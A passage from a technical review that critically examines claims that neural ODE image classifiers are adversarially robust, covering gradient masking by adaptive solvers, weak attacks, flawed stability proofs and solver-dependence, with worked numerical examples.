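Under PGD, TisODE improved only slightly on the plain neural ODE, by 0.2 points on MNIST, 1.0 on SVHN and 2.2 on ImgNet10 in the first table. Its advantage was much larger with adversarial training. Yan and colleagues trained a CNN, a neural ODE and TisODE on FGSM examples from MNIST with a budget of 0.3, then attacked them with PGD at the same budget. The CNN scored 5.3%, the neural ODE 12.3% and TisODE 78.9%. All three scored above 98% under FGSM, so the CNN and the neural ODE had learned to resist only the attack they trained on, while TisODE had partly avoided this. TisODE's score under PGD is still well below the 96.56% that Zhang and colleagues reported for PGD training at that budget.

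### A claim to beat adversarial training

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020), in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, reported that an ordinarily trained neural ODE was more robust than adversarially trained ResNets. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255 was 59.06%. They compared this with Zhang and colleagues' published results for PreAct ResNet-18s trained with PGD, TRADES and YOPO, the best of which was 44.72%. The neural ODE classified only 69.94% of clean images correctly, compared with 84% to 86% for the three ResNets.

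Chu and colleagues prove a form of Grönwall's bound on how much an input change can grow under Euler's method, and argue that ResNets lose this protection because their step size is 1. But the bound holds for every positive step size, including 1. It is also far too loose to explain robustness. Their CIFAR-10 model ran for a time of 500, so even with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, the bound would allow an input change to grow by a factor of e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

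They also trained eleven 56-layer ResNets with step sizes from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰, found no clear gain in robustness, and concluded that ResNets can't be naturally robust. But this experiment did not approach the continuous limit, because the number of layers stayed the same. A 56-layer ResNet has 27 residual blocks, so with a step size of 0.001 it covers a total time of only 0.027, and its blocks hardly change the state.

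The attacks were too weak to establish robustness. Accuracy under FGSM barely changed as the budget grew, from 60.70% at 8/255 to 60.67% at 20/255 on CIFAR-10, and from 97.50% at 0.2 to 97.48% at 0.5 on MNIST. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image a single label, which is right for only one of the ten digits, so true robust accuracy at this budget can't exceed about 11%. The scores of 97.48% under FGSM and 75.23% under 40-step PGD therefore show that both attacks missed successful perturbations that must exist. The same argument applies to the adversarially trained TisODE, which scored 66.5% on MNIST under FGSM at 0.5.

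Chu and colleagues also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. It starts from a heavily altered image that the model gets wrong, then reduces the alteration while keeping the error. On CIFAR-10 the attack defeated the neural ODE, which did better than a ResNet-50 only for perturbations above 33 on the 0 to 255 scale, about four times the usual budget. On MNIST the attack had almost no effect, but it was limited to 1,000 queries per image, which is few for a random search in 784 dimensions. Large changes that fool the model must also exist on MNIST, by the grey-image argument.

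Their models used dopri5, an adaptive solver. Another group soon found the same pattern, high accuracy under PGD but failure under other attacks, and traced it to the solver.

### A network built to rotate its state

The paper whose eigenvalue proof came up earlier, *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, began as a proposal for a robust architecture. Huang, Yu and colleagues first circulated it in 2020 and published it in 2022. (They are a different group from Huang, Xu and colleagues, who wrote *Learning with a Strong Adversary*.) Their block adds an auxiliary state z to the state x and lets each drive the other:

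dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx),

dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz).

Here σ is an activation function, γ ≥ 0 is a damping factor, and the block's output is z at the final time. The two weight matrices, W and −Wᵀ, combine into a skew-symmetric matrix, which changes sign when transposed. Without σ and γ, the equations would rotate the combined state (x, z) without changing its length or the length of any displacement. Haber and Ruthotto had proposed a similar design for ResNets in 2017.

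Huang and colleagues built two networks from this block. SONet uses it throughout a ten-layer ResNet, including the first convolution and the final classifier. SOBlock uses it only for the first convolution.

### Does the proof support the claimed stability?

The theorem assumes a strictly increasing σ and a small positive γ. According to the theorem, for any limit on the output change, a small enough input change keeps the output within that limit, however long the block runs. The proof shows that the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts, concludes that the combined state's length never increases, and from this concludes that nearby runs stay close.

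The eigenvalue step is right. The Jacobian is D(A − γI), where A is the skew-symmetric matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. It has the same eigenvalues as D^{1/2}(A − γI)D^{1/2}, whose symmetric part is −γD, so their real parts are negative.

The second step fails even with one number in each state. Take σ = tanh, W = 1 and no damping, and start from x = z = 2, since SONet's feature blocks start with z equal to x. The quantity

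ln cosh x + ln cosh z

stays constant, because its rate of change is −tanh x · tanh z + tanh z · tanh x = 0. The state starts with length 2.83. When x reaches zero, about two units of time later, z has to be 3.34 to keep the quantity constant, so the length has grown to 3.34. A very small damping hardly changes this, although it makes the eigenvalues' real parts negative.

The last step fails too, because a limit on the length of each state doesn't limit how fast two states separate. In the undamped example, the state follows a closed orbit. A very small orbit takes about 6.3 units of time, and the orbit through (2, 2) takes about 16. If two runs start close together on different orbits, one gradually gets ahead of the other until they are on opposite sides of their orbits.

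A different argument shows long-run stability when the damping γ is positive and σ = tanh, because every state eventually decays to zero. But differences between classes also decay, and all the main experiments set γ to 0. Even perfect rotation would only preserve a perturbation's size, and in SOBlock the perturbation would then pass through ordinary residual layers, which can amplify it.

### PGD against CW and SPSA

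Huang and colleagues trained SONet and SOBlock on clean CIFAR-10 images and compared them with a ten-layer ResNet trained with TRADES. The table gives the results for the 64-channel models with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), using the TRADES model with the stronger emphasis on robustness.

| Attack | SONet | SOBlock | ResNet with TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36% | 91.57% | 76.29% |
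| PGD, 20 steps | 61.62% | 62.35% | 45.24% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 24.25% | 55.43% | 44.70% |
| CW | 11.20% | 0% | 39.77% |
| SPSA | 15.10% | 11.68% | 65.97% |

SOBlock appears more robust than TRADES under 20-step PGD, where its accuracy is 17 points higher, and its clean accuracy is 15 points higher. But it scores 0% under the CW attack, as do the 32-channel versions of SONet and SOBlock.

The SPSA results are the clearest sign of gradient masking. Huang and colleagues gave SPSA only 20 iterations, so it should be a weaker attack than PGD. It was weaker against the TRADES model, which scored 66% under SPSA and 45% under PGD. But SPSA was far more successful than PGD against SOBlock, so PGD's exact gradients were less useful to the attacker than SPSA's rough estimates.

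The PGD results also fit poorly with the stability theory. Replacing one layer made the network more robust than replacing all of them, especially against 1,000-step attacks. If the robustness came from stable blocks, SONet, which replaces every layer, should have been more robust.

### How an adaptive solver hides the gradient

To find the cause, Huang and colleagues built SOBlock on a larger network, a Wide ResNet-34, and trained it with different solvers. They did the same for a plain neural ODE, which lacks SOBlock's skew-symmetric structure. In the table, the number after dopri5 is the error tolerance, and the two fixed-step solvers take a single step of size h = 1.

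| Model | Solver | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOBlock | Euler | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | Fourth-order Runge-Kutta | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
| SOBlock | dopri5, 0.1 | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| SOBlock | dopri5, 0.001 | 94.32% | 63.87% | 46.20% |
| Neural ODE | Euler | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Neural ODE | dopri5, 0.1 | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| Neural ODE | dopri5, 0.001 | 87.54% | 36.19% | 7.75% |

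With two other adaptive solvers, SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD was between 58% and 67%. All of the adaptive solvers and none of the fixed-step ones made the network appear robust, whether or not the block was skew-symmetric.

After each step, dopri5 multiplies the step size by (1/err)^{1/5} and a safety factor, where err is the ratio of estimated to permitted error. This ratio depends on the state, and therefore on the input, so an attack that changes the input also changes the steps. At a tolerance of 0.1, dopri5 covered the unit interval in two steps, and the first ended at time 0.262 after one PGD iteration, 0.253 after 100 and 0.244 after 1,000. At a tolerance of 0.001, the end of the first step moved only from 0.097 to 0.094, but the solver took an extra step after 1,000 iterations.

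The equation dx/dt = −x/2 shows why this can mislead an attacker. Suppose a solver integrates it over one unit of time. The solver first tries a single step of h = 1, compares Euler's result with Heun's, and keeps Heun's if they differ by at most 0.25. Otherwise it takes two steps of 0.5. For the single step, Euler's and Heun's results differ by x/8, so the solver accepts it for inputs up to 2.

- For inputs up to 2, the output is 0.625 times the input.
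- For inputs just above 2, it is 0.610 times the input.

An attacker who wants to raise the output from an input of 1.99 finds a slope of 0.625 and increases the input. But the output falls from 1.244 at 1.99 to 1.239 at 2.03, because it jumps down at 2. The slope is positive on both sides of 2 and doesn't reflect the jump, which is absent from the exact solution. In a network with thousands of dimensions, PGD relies on small slopes of the loss, and errors of this kind can change their signs.

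If the attack solves the costate equation backwards, the solver adds its own numerical errors to the gradient, and these can be large at a tolerance of 0.1.

But solver error doesn't explain everything. Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100 reduced the movement of the steps from about 0.01 to about 0.001, yet SOBlock's accuracy under 20-step PGD fell by only seven points. With the other two adaptive solvers, accuracy was highest at the middle tolerance of 0.01. CW also uses gradients that pass through the solver, and it brought SOBlock's accuracy to 0%, so those gradients must still have contained enough information for an attack.

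PGD and CW differ mainly in the loss. Unlike the cross-entropy used by PGD, the CW loss keeps a useful gradient when the network is confident. Huang and colleagues trained for 350 epochs with no weight decay, which tends to produce large scores and high confidence. A likely explanation is that solver errors matter most when the true gradient is tiny, so they ruin PGD on cross-entropy but leave CW usable. High confidence alone wouldn't stop PGD, since the fixed-step models also trained without weight decay and PGD defeated them completely.

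Each row of the table is also a separately trained network, so the comparison mixes the solver's effect on the weights with its effect on the attack. A better test would record the steps the solver takes on a clean image, hold them fixed while PGD searches, and then classify the result with the normal solver. If accuracy fell to near zero, the changing steps would be what had hindered the attack. Because of this sensitivity to the solver, some researchers deliberately use its tolerance as a defence.

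### What is left of the early advantage?

Gradient masking by adaptive solvers is consistent with the results of Chu and colleagues, who used dopri5 at long integration times and saw a gradient-free attack succeed on CIFAR-10. It can't explain the gap that Yan and colleagues measured, because their solver took ten equal steps for every image and their gradients were those of the discrete network they tested.

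Weak attacks better explain much of that gap. The largest differences were under FGSM, and catastrophic overfitting shows that a network can resist FGSM while failing completely under PGD. The paper reports just one PGD result for models trained only on clean images, the MNIST control (11.8% against 4.8%). It doesn't state how many steps PGD took, and it includes neither CW nor a gradient-free attack.

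The models were also small. The CIFAR-10 network in the appendix has five convolutional layers and one linear layer. In that experiment, the neural ODE led by 6.9 points under FGSM at 8/255 (31.2% against 24.3%). This result may not carry over to a large network.

Weight decay complicates the comparison with Huang and colleagues. Yan and colleagues used it partly to stop the early convolutional layers from amplifying a perturbation before it reaches the ODE, and it may have given both of their models some real robustness that the networks of Huang and colleagues lacked. Yan and colleagues also used ten small solver steps rather than a single large one. The 0% that Huang and colleagues found for fixed-step solvers therefore doesn't directly refute the earlier results. Neither paper varied the weight decay, so its contribution is unknown.

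The strongest evidence for a real difference comes from the tests with random noise, because gradient masking cannot affect them. On SVHN with the heaviest noise, the neural ODE led by 78.2% to 60.9%. With training on noisy images, that lead narrowed to 95.1% against 90.6%, and the two models tied at 92.6% on ImgNet10. Yan and colleagues did not report noise results for the control with equal numbers of evaluations, so repeated use of the same weights might explain this advantage too.

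### Later tests of the same models

Kang and colleagues retested neural ODEs and TisODE as baselines for their own defence. They trained both on MNIST without noisy images and attacked them with a budget of 0.3. The neural ODE's accuracy was 31.4% under FGSM but 0.29% under PGD, while TisODE's was 45.9% under FGSM and 0.4% under PGD. They also tested the convolutional layers of a large pretrained network on CIFAR-100, followed by no ODE, a plain neural ODE or TisODE. All three versions classified about 88% of clean images correctly. Under AutoAttack with an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy fell to 0.00% without an ODE, 1.33% with the neural ODE and 4.06% with TisODE.

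These tests used a fifth-order Runge-Kutta solver instead of Euler steps, so they don't replicate the original setup. Kang and colleagues also stood to benefit from weak baselines, and their own Lyapunov-based defence did badly in a later re-evaluation, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). But the baselines' low scores are still informative, because accuracy under any attack is an upper limit on true robustness.

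The closest replication is a small study by hongsuh7, which trained 11 networks with four Euler steps of 1/4 and 15 with a single step of 1. Average accuracy under FGSM at 0.15 was 63.4% with four steps and 57.5% with one, but the difference means little because the standard deviations were 23 and 27 points. More than half of the networks did very badly, and the rest formed a separate cluster with much better results. Yan and colleagues trained only three networks of each kind, although theirs varied much less. In hongsuh7's study, accuracy under PGD was close to zero for both step sizes, and the four-step networks had no advantage under heavy random noise.

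After adversarial training with FGSM, the four-step networks had a small but statistically significant lead at a budget of 0.15, with 95.7% against 95.1%. At 0.3 the lead was 1.2 percentage points and barely significant, and at larger budgets there was no significant difference. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) also compares one Euler step with ten on MNIST and finds that robust accuracy varies with the step size and the choice of fixed-step method.

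More recent work on neural ODEs sometimes includes a check for gradient masking. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (2025) attacked its regularised MNIST models directly, then with adversarial examples made for an unregularised neural ODE of the same architecture. At a budget of 0.03, accuracy was 64.9% under direct PGD and 89.3% under the transferred examples. Direct attacks should be more successful when gradients are useful, so this suggests the gradients aren't masked. It doesn't prove it, because transferred examples can also fail when two models have different weaknesses. CW and SPSA would be harder tests, since they revealed SOBlock's weakness after 1,000 steps of PGD had left its accuracy at 55%.

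## Does changing the solver or the step make a network more robust?

The adaptive solvers in the previous section made networks appear robust by accident. Other researchers have changed the solver or its step size to make networks more robust. Most relied on numerical stability, which keeps errors from growing as a solver advances.

### Explicit and implicit steps

Under dx/dt = −λx, with λ > 0, a displacement shrinks by a factor of e^{−hλ} over a time h. Explicit Euler uses the rate of change at the current state, so one step gives

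x_{k+1} = (1 − hλ) x_k.

Implicit Euler uses the rate at the new state. Solving x_{k+1} = x_k − hλ x_{k+1} gives

x_{k+1} = x_k/(1 + hλ).

The table compares the two for hλ = 3.

| Method | Factor per step | A displacement of 0.01 after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | 0.05 | 0.000000003 |
| Explicit Euler | −2 | −0.32 |
| Implicit Euler | 0.25 | 0.00001 |

Explicit Euler shrinks displacements only if hλ is below 2, while implicit Euler does so for every positive hλ. Smaller steps or implicit steps can therefore stabilize an unstable ResNet.

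This kind of stability helps only where the equation shrinks displacements. A classifier also has to push classes apart, so its dynamics usually expand in some directions, and an attacker will look for those. Under dx/dt = μx with hμ = 0.5, one step multiplies a displacement by 1.65 in the exact solution, 1.5 with explicit Euler and 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 with implicit Euler, so implicit Euler amplifies an attack the most here, even though it is considered the more stable method.

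### A smaller step factor

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust ResNet*, took the simpler remedy. (They are a different group from the one that wrote *You Only Propagate Once*.) Their layers compute

x_{k+1} = x_k + h f(x_k, θ_k)

with h = 0.1 instead of 1, which adds no computation. They show that an input displacement of size ε becomes at most ε + hDW after D layers, where W is an assumed limit on how much the displacement changes the output of f in any layer. With D = 100 and W = 1, reducing h from 1 to 0.1 lowers the bound from ε + 100 to ε + 10.

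Training can cancel this gain, because multiplying the output of every f by ten restores the original network and raises W tenfold. But this didn't happen in a 218-layer ResNet, where the average weight size in the second layer over training was 51 and 106 in two runs with h = 1, but 4.5 and 4.1 with h = 0.1. The step factor therefore affects which network training finds, even though the same networks are possible with either value of h.

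Zhang and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images and tested on clean ones, and the network with h = 0.1 was more accurate at every noise level. The experiments measured tolerance of noisy training data and used neither adversarial attacks nor adversarial training. The best value of h was near 0.1 for networks of 110 and 218 layers, and accuracy fell when h was as small as 0.001. Chu and colleagues later varied h in 56-layer ResNets and found no clear gain in robustness.

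### Damping the skip connection

The damped network of Yang and colleagues keeps a step of 1 but scales the skip connection by 1 − λ_k. Without f, a layer would multiply every displacement by 1 − λ_k, so the explicit Euler condition requires λ_k to be between 0 and 2. Damping adds one trainable number per layer and almost no computation. Yang and colleagues trained the network only on clean images.

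Robustness depended strongly on the initial values of λ_k. The table gives results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, attacked with 20-step PGD at 2/255, a quarter of the usual perturbation size.

| Initial λ_k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No damping | 93.6% | 5.6% |
| 0 to 0.1 | 93.5% | 8.0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 93.3% | 16.5% |
| 0.2 to 0.25 | 92.3% | 31.7% |
| 0.25 to 0.3 | 91.6% | 36.3% |
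| 0.3 to 0.4 | 90.6% | 40.8% |

With the strongest damping, one run in five failed to learn anything, and the last row excludes it. The skip connections weaken the image as well as the perturbation. With λ_k = 0.2 in all 54 blocks, they alone would pass on 0.8⁵⁴ of the input, about six parts in a million, so f has to rebuild the signal along the way.

Some of the improvement is probably real, because average accuracy under four kinds of random noise rose from 53.7% to 72.7%, and gradient masking can't explain that. But the protection is limited to small perturbations and easy datasets. On CIFAR-100, damping raised accuracy at 2/255 only from 2.1% to 4.8%.

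### Implicit Euler skip connections

*Implicit Euler Skip Connections* (Li, He and Lin, 2020) changes the solver to implicit Euler. Each layer then has to find a state x_{k+1} that satisfies x_{k+1} = x_k + f(x_{k+1}, θ_k). The method approximates this state in three steps.

1. Compute the ordinary residual output, z = x_k + f(x_k, θ_k).
2. Measure the error r = ‖z − x_k − f(z, θ_k)‖², which is zero for an exact implicit step.
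3. Move z down the gradient of r by a small step γ, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until z has moved K times.

Training takes about K + 1 times as much computation as training an ordinary ResNet. Most of the experiments used K = 1, which can be far from an implicit step. For example, when f(x) = −3x and γ = 0.05, the ordinary layer multiplies a displacement by −2. After one correction the factor is 1.6, which still amplifies the displacement, and after a second it is −0.56. An exact implicit step would multiply the displacement by 0.25.

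Li and colleagues prove that an exact implicit network is at least as likely as a ResNet to have no layer that enlarges a small displacement. The proof assumes that the Jacobians of f have the same distribution in both networks. Training may break this assumption, since the two networks can learn different Jacobians to separate the same classes. Requiring that no direction expands at any layer is also a strict condition for a classifier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training rarely meets their conditions and that their network can't withstand strong attacks without adversarial training. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, their network was 68.7% accurate under FGSM at 1/255, compared with 67.9% for the ResNet.

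The main results therefore come from networks that combine the implicit layers with adversarial training. All the networks in the table use K = 1 and are tested on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD at 8/255.

| Network and training | Ordinary skip connections | Implicit Euler skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-34, PGD training | 42.7% | 43.9% |
| ResNet-50, PGD training | 44.1% | 45.3% |
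| Wide ResNet-34, TRADES | 55.5% | 58.1% |

With 100 attack steps, the Wide ResNet's lead grew slightly, to 57.0% against 54.0%. Clean accuracy was about the same or a little higher in every pair.

Extra depth doesn't seem to explain the gain. Li and colleagues also built a 58-layer network by using the weights of a ResNet-34 twice in adjacent blocks. After three-step PGD training, it scored 36.1% under PGD, compared with 36.0% for the ordinary ResNet-34 and 37.1% for the implicit version. In Yan and colleagues' neural ODE, by contrast, most of the advantage on MNIST came from using the same weights repeatedly.

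A gain of one to three points is plausible, but the attacks used leave some doubt. The CW attack was weaker than PGD, leaving the implicit Wide ResNet at 66.3% accuracy. There is no AutoAttack result, and the gain could shrink under that attack, as SLIM's gain over PGD training did. A test with adversarial examples transferred from another network used a perturbation budget of 16/255, so we can't compare it with the direct attacks to check for gradient masking.

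### Changing the tolerance after training

Users can also change a neural ODE solver's error tolerance after training. In *On the Robustness to Adversarial Examples of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues trained a model consisting almost entirely of one ODE on clean CIFAR-10 images at a tolerance of 0.001, then varied the tolerance for the attack and the classification together. The table shows how often ten-step PGD fooled the model. The L-infinity budgets are on a scale of 0 to 1, so 0.03 is close to the usual 8/255.

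| Tolerance | Error on clean images | Attack success, 0.01 | Attack success, 0.03 | Attack success, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.1% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 9.2% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 9.3% | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10.6% | 35% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 28% | 81% | 97% |

Carrara and colleagues suggest that a less precise solver blurs the decision boundary and weakens the perturbation as it passes through the ODE. They found that the hidden states of clean and attacked images stayed closer together when the tolerance was loose. But they made new adversarial examples for each tolerance, so the distance may have been smaller only because those examples were less harmful. A loose tolerance also makes the attacker's gradient less accurate. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a loose tolerance raised a network's accuracy under the PGD attack, but the CW attack defeated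 the same network completely.

In a follow-up by the same group, *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Neural ODE Image Classifiers*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues (2022) report that the CW attack fooled the CIFAR-10 model on every image at every tolerance. However, the average change needed to fool it was about six times larger at a tolerance of 1 than at 0.0001.

Carrara and colleagues then fixed the attacker's solver tolerance at 0.001 and drew the defender's at random between 0.00001 and 0.1. Accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images was lowest when the two matched and rose to about 60% at the loosest tolerances. They used this to build a detector that classifies each image at 20 random tolerances and accepts it only if all the labels agree. It accepted 92% of natural images and 15% of attacked ones, but the attacker didn't know about the detector.

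### Can an informed attacker adapt?

Suppose a model solves dx/dt = −x/2 for one unit of time and assigns class A to outputs above 1. One Euler step multiplies the input by 0.5, two steps by 0.5625, and the exact solution by 0.607. The decision boundary is therefore at an input of 2 with one step, 1.78 with two, and 1.65 with the exact solution.

An attacker who knows only the one-step solver will move an input of 2.5 to 1.99. The two-step solver turns 1.99 into 1.12, which restores the correct label. An attacker who prepares for all three solvers can move the input to 1.64, which all three misclassify, but this requires a change of 0.86 instead of 0.51. The detector would also reject natural inputs between 1.65 and 2, because the solvers give them different labels.

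Carrara and colleagues tested an attacker who can choose among five solver tolerances from 0.0001 to 1. They counted only attacks that succeeded when the attacker and defender used the same tolerance. With the pair of tolerances that most favored the defender, 66.2% of these attacks failed on CIFAR-10 and 78.3% failed on MNIST. Each attack targeted a single tolerance, whereas a fully informed attacker would average gradients over the whole range, as Expectation over Transformation does for random noise. Carrara and colleagues suggest that such an attack would require a large perturbation, but they didn't test it.

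A PGD attack would probably succeed at the usual budget. The CW attack stops just across the decision boundary, where a small change in the solver can undo it. PGD can go further, and at a budget of 0.03 it already made the model misclassify every image at the two tightest tolerances. A defence that switches between solvers would also need to be tested against PGD.

### Networks that depend on their solver

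If a trained model represents a differential equation, a more accurate solver should give nearly the same predictions. In *ResNet After All?*, Ott, Katiyar and colleagues (2020) tested this by training neural ODEs with various step sizes and then running each one with smaller steps. Models trained with large steps lost much of their accuracy.

A classifier trained with one step size can fail with another, as the equation dx/dt = −3x shows. With T = 1 and a single Euler step, the output is −2 times the input, so a classifier can learn that negative outputs belong to positive inputs. With two steps of 0.5, the output is 0.25 times the input and every label is wrong. The classifier relied on the single step making trajectories from opposite sides of zero cross, which exact solutions can't do.

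Ott and colleagues saw crossings of this kind in a model trained with steps of 1/2 to separate concentric rings of points. They also describe a subtler dependence on the solver, in which trajectories don't cross but the solver's small errors build up into a consistent pattern that the last layer learns to use. Neither problem shows up in accuracy, since models trained with coarse and fine steps did about equally well when tested with the solver used in training.

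Below a critical step size, the dependence disappeared. *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that Euler's method needs between 9 and 16 evaluations of f to get below that size on MNIST, between 17 and 33 on CIFAR-10, and between 65 and 129 on the rings. The ten Euler steps that Yan and colleagues used are at the low end of the MNIST range and below the CIFAR-10 range, although their networks were different.

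The earlier version also gives an algorithm that adjusts the solver's step size during training. Every 50 training iterations, it compares the model's accuracy on one batch with the same model's accuracy under a more accurate solver. If accuracy is much lower with the more accurate solver, the algorithm reduces the step size. Otherwise, it cautiously increases it. On CIFAR-10 it used 21.9 evaluations on average and reached 55.0% accuracy, about the same as the best solver-independent model from a full search over step sizes. The networks were very simple, with a single ODE acting directly on the image.

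### How close is a trained ResNet to an ODE?

An ordinary ResNet has separate weights in each layer, so there is no finer solver to test it with until someone decides what happens between the layers. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* considers N layers with steps of 1/N and any smooth f that matches each layer at its own time. The gap between the ResNet and the ODE is then at most

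C (e^L − 1)/(2NL),

where L is the Lipschitz constant of f and C is the largest acceleration of the state. Extra layers close the gap only if C stays bounded. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, the dynamics have to change by that amount in a time of 1/N, so C grows in proportion to N and cancels the benefit.

For example, let the weights alternate between 1 and −1 from layer to layer, and let f = θ². Each of the ResNet's N layers adds 1/N, for a total of 1. If the weights instead move linearly from one value to the next, they pass through zero and θ² averages 1/3, so the ODE adds only 1/3. The gap is 2/3 at any depth. Interpolating the outputs of f rather than the weights would give a total of 1 and no gap, so which ODE corresponds to a ResNet also depends on the choice of interpolation.

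For linear layers, f = θx, the paper proves that training keeps the weights of neighbouring layers close if they start nearly equal and if the weights and the initial loss are small enough. The network then approaches an ODE with an error proportional to 1/N. There is no such proof for nonlinear networks, and a 300-layer ResNet trained on a simple function still learned crossing trajectories.

The practical evidence is mixed as well. The paper reports an attempt to train a ResNet-101 on ImageNet by reconstructing the hidden states backwards, as one can with an ODE. This failed in a stage of 23 blocks. It worked in a much deeper network with 100 blocks per stage, where the blocks within each stage started with the same weights. Fine-tuning raised that network's accuracy from 73.1% to 75.1%. But successful reconstruction doesn't establish that a ResNet follows an ODE, because the reconstruction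 error depends on the size of each layer's correction, not on how smoothly the layers vary.

### What this means for robustness arguments

Several arguments in earlier sections rely on properties of exact solutions, such as trajectories that never cross or displacements that shrink at a known rate. In 2025, De Marinis and colleagues still described preserving these properties in the discrete network as a key challenge.

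A contracting ODE can become an expanding network, as dx/dt = −3x does with steps of 1. To find a safe step, let μ < 0 be an upper limit on the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian J, and C an upper limit on its ordinary norm. After one Euler step,

‖ξ + hJξ‖² ≤ (1 + 2hμ + h²C²) ‖ξ‖².

Displacements are guaranteed to shrink if the step size h is below 2|μ|/C². With μ = −0.1 and C = 10, this requires steps under 0.002, or more than 500 layers per unit of time. An ordinary ResNet, with a step of 1, would need much smaller Jacobians to meet this condition.

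With explicit Euler, no step size is safe for designs based on rotation, such as the blocks of Huang and colleagues. If J rotates the state at a rate of 1, the exact solution preserves the length of every displacement, but each Euler step with h = 1 multiplies it by √2. Ten layers therefore amplify an attack by a factor of 32. Covering the same time in 100 steps of 0.1 reduces this factor to 1.6. Ten layers of implicit Euler with h = 1 shrink displacements by a factor of 32, but they also shrink the differences between classes.

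Ott and colleagues' check should therefore come before any argument from ODE theory, and it should compare robust accuracy as well as clean accuracy, with a new attack for each solver setting. Carrara and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model passes on clean accuracy alone, since tightening the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001 changed its clean error by only 0.1 points, but the same change raised the success rate of PGD at a budget of 0.01 from 68% to 73%. For a ResNet with separate weights in every layer, it is safer to bound the factors I + hJ_k directly, since they determine what happens to a small perturbation whether or not the network is close to an ODE.

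## Can the dynamics pull a perturbed input back to the right answer?

Changing the solver affects how closely a network follows its differential equation, but it doesn't change the equation's solution. Several groups have instead tried to make a clean image and its perturbed copy reach the same final state, either by training the dynamics or by correcting the hidden state during inference.

### Equilibria and their basins

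An equilibrium of dx/dt = f(x) is a state x* with f(x*) = 0, so a trajectory that starts there stays there. It is Lyapunov stable if, for any distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of x* stays within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if it is Lyapunov stable and trajectories that start close enough to x* converge to it. The basin of attraction of x* is the set of starting points whose trajectories converge to x*. For example, under dx/dt = 0, every state is a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium but none is asymptotically stable.

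The equation dx/dt = x − x³ has equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The derivative of the right-hand side is −2 at −1 and 1, so these equilibria are asymptotically stable. At 0 the derivative is 1, so that equilibrium is unstable. Solutions that start above 0 converge to 1 and those that start below 0 converge to −1, so 0 is the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

| Start | State at t = 1 | State at t = 5 |
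|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.650 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.264 | 0.998 |
| −0.05 | −0.135 | −0.991 |

If the clean input is 0.30, a change of −0.20 has almost vanished by t = 5. A change of −0.35 crosses the boundary, and the dynamics then carry the state to the wrong equilibrium. The final state, at t = 5, no longer shows that the input was close to the boundary.

This ODE never changes the sign of x, so running it before a classifier that uses only the sign would add no robustness. The flow helps only if the boundary between its basins is better placed than the classifier's own. Suppose the classifier's threshold is 0.2. Without the ODE, a change of just over 0.1 flips the label of an input at 0.3. If the classifier is applied after five units of time, its threshold corresponds to an original input of 0.0014, so flipping the label takes a change of almost 0.3. But if inputs near 0.1 belong to the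 negative class, adding the flow makes the classifier mislabel them. Training still has to put the boundary between the classes and away from the data, as for any robust classifier.

Alfarra and colleagues proposed a defence with this limitation. It adjusts each image to raise the network's confidence in the class it already predicts, and they reported 79.2% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* reports 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence under an attack that uses only the predicted labels.

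Convergence also shrinks the gradient an attacker can use. For a start at 0.3, a tiny change in the input is multiplied by 1.4 at t = 1, by 0.0017 at t = 5, and by less than a ten-millionth at t = 10. A gradient attack may therefore fail to find the other basin, even though it is no further away.

### SODEF: a stable ODE near the output

Kang and colleagues built their 2021 defence, SODEF, from three parts: a feature extractor, usually a pretrained image network; an ODE layer that acts on the extracted features; and a fixed linear classifier. The classifier represents each class by a unit vector, and these vectors point as far apart as possible, which should keep the equilibria of different classes well separated. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is −1/9.

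Training adds three penalties to the usual loss, all evaluated at the features z(0) that enter the ODE:

- The length of f(z(0)), so that the features lie close to an equilibrium.
- A function of the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries, which pushes them to be negative.
- A function of the absolute off-diagonal entries minus the absolute diagonal entries, which pushes the diagonal to dominate.

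If every diagonal entry is negative and larger in absolute value than the other entries in its row combined, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. This condition is stronger than requiring negative real parts alone, which can still let a displacement grow before it shrinks. It makes the largest coordinate of any displacement shrink immediately, and it excludes the amplifying matrix used earlier, whose first row is −1 and 10.

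The penalties don't fully enforce the condition because they add up all the rows, and a strong row can compensate for weak ones. Take

J = [[−10, 0, 0], [0, −1, 3], [0, 3, −1]].

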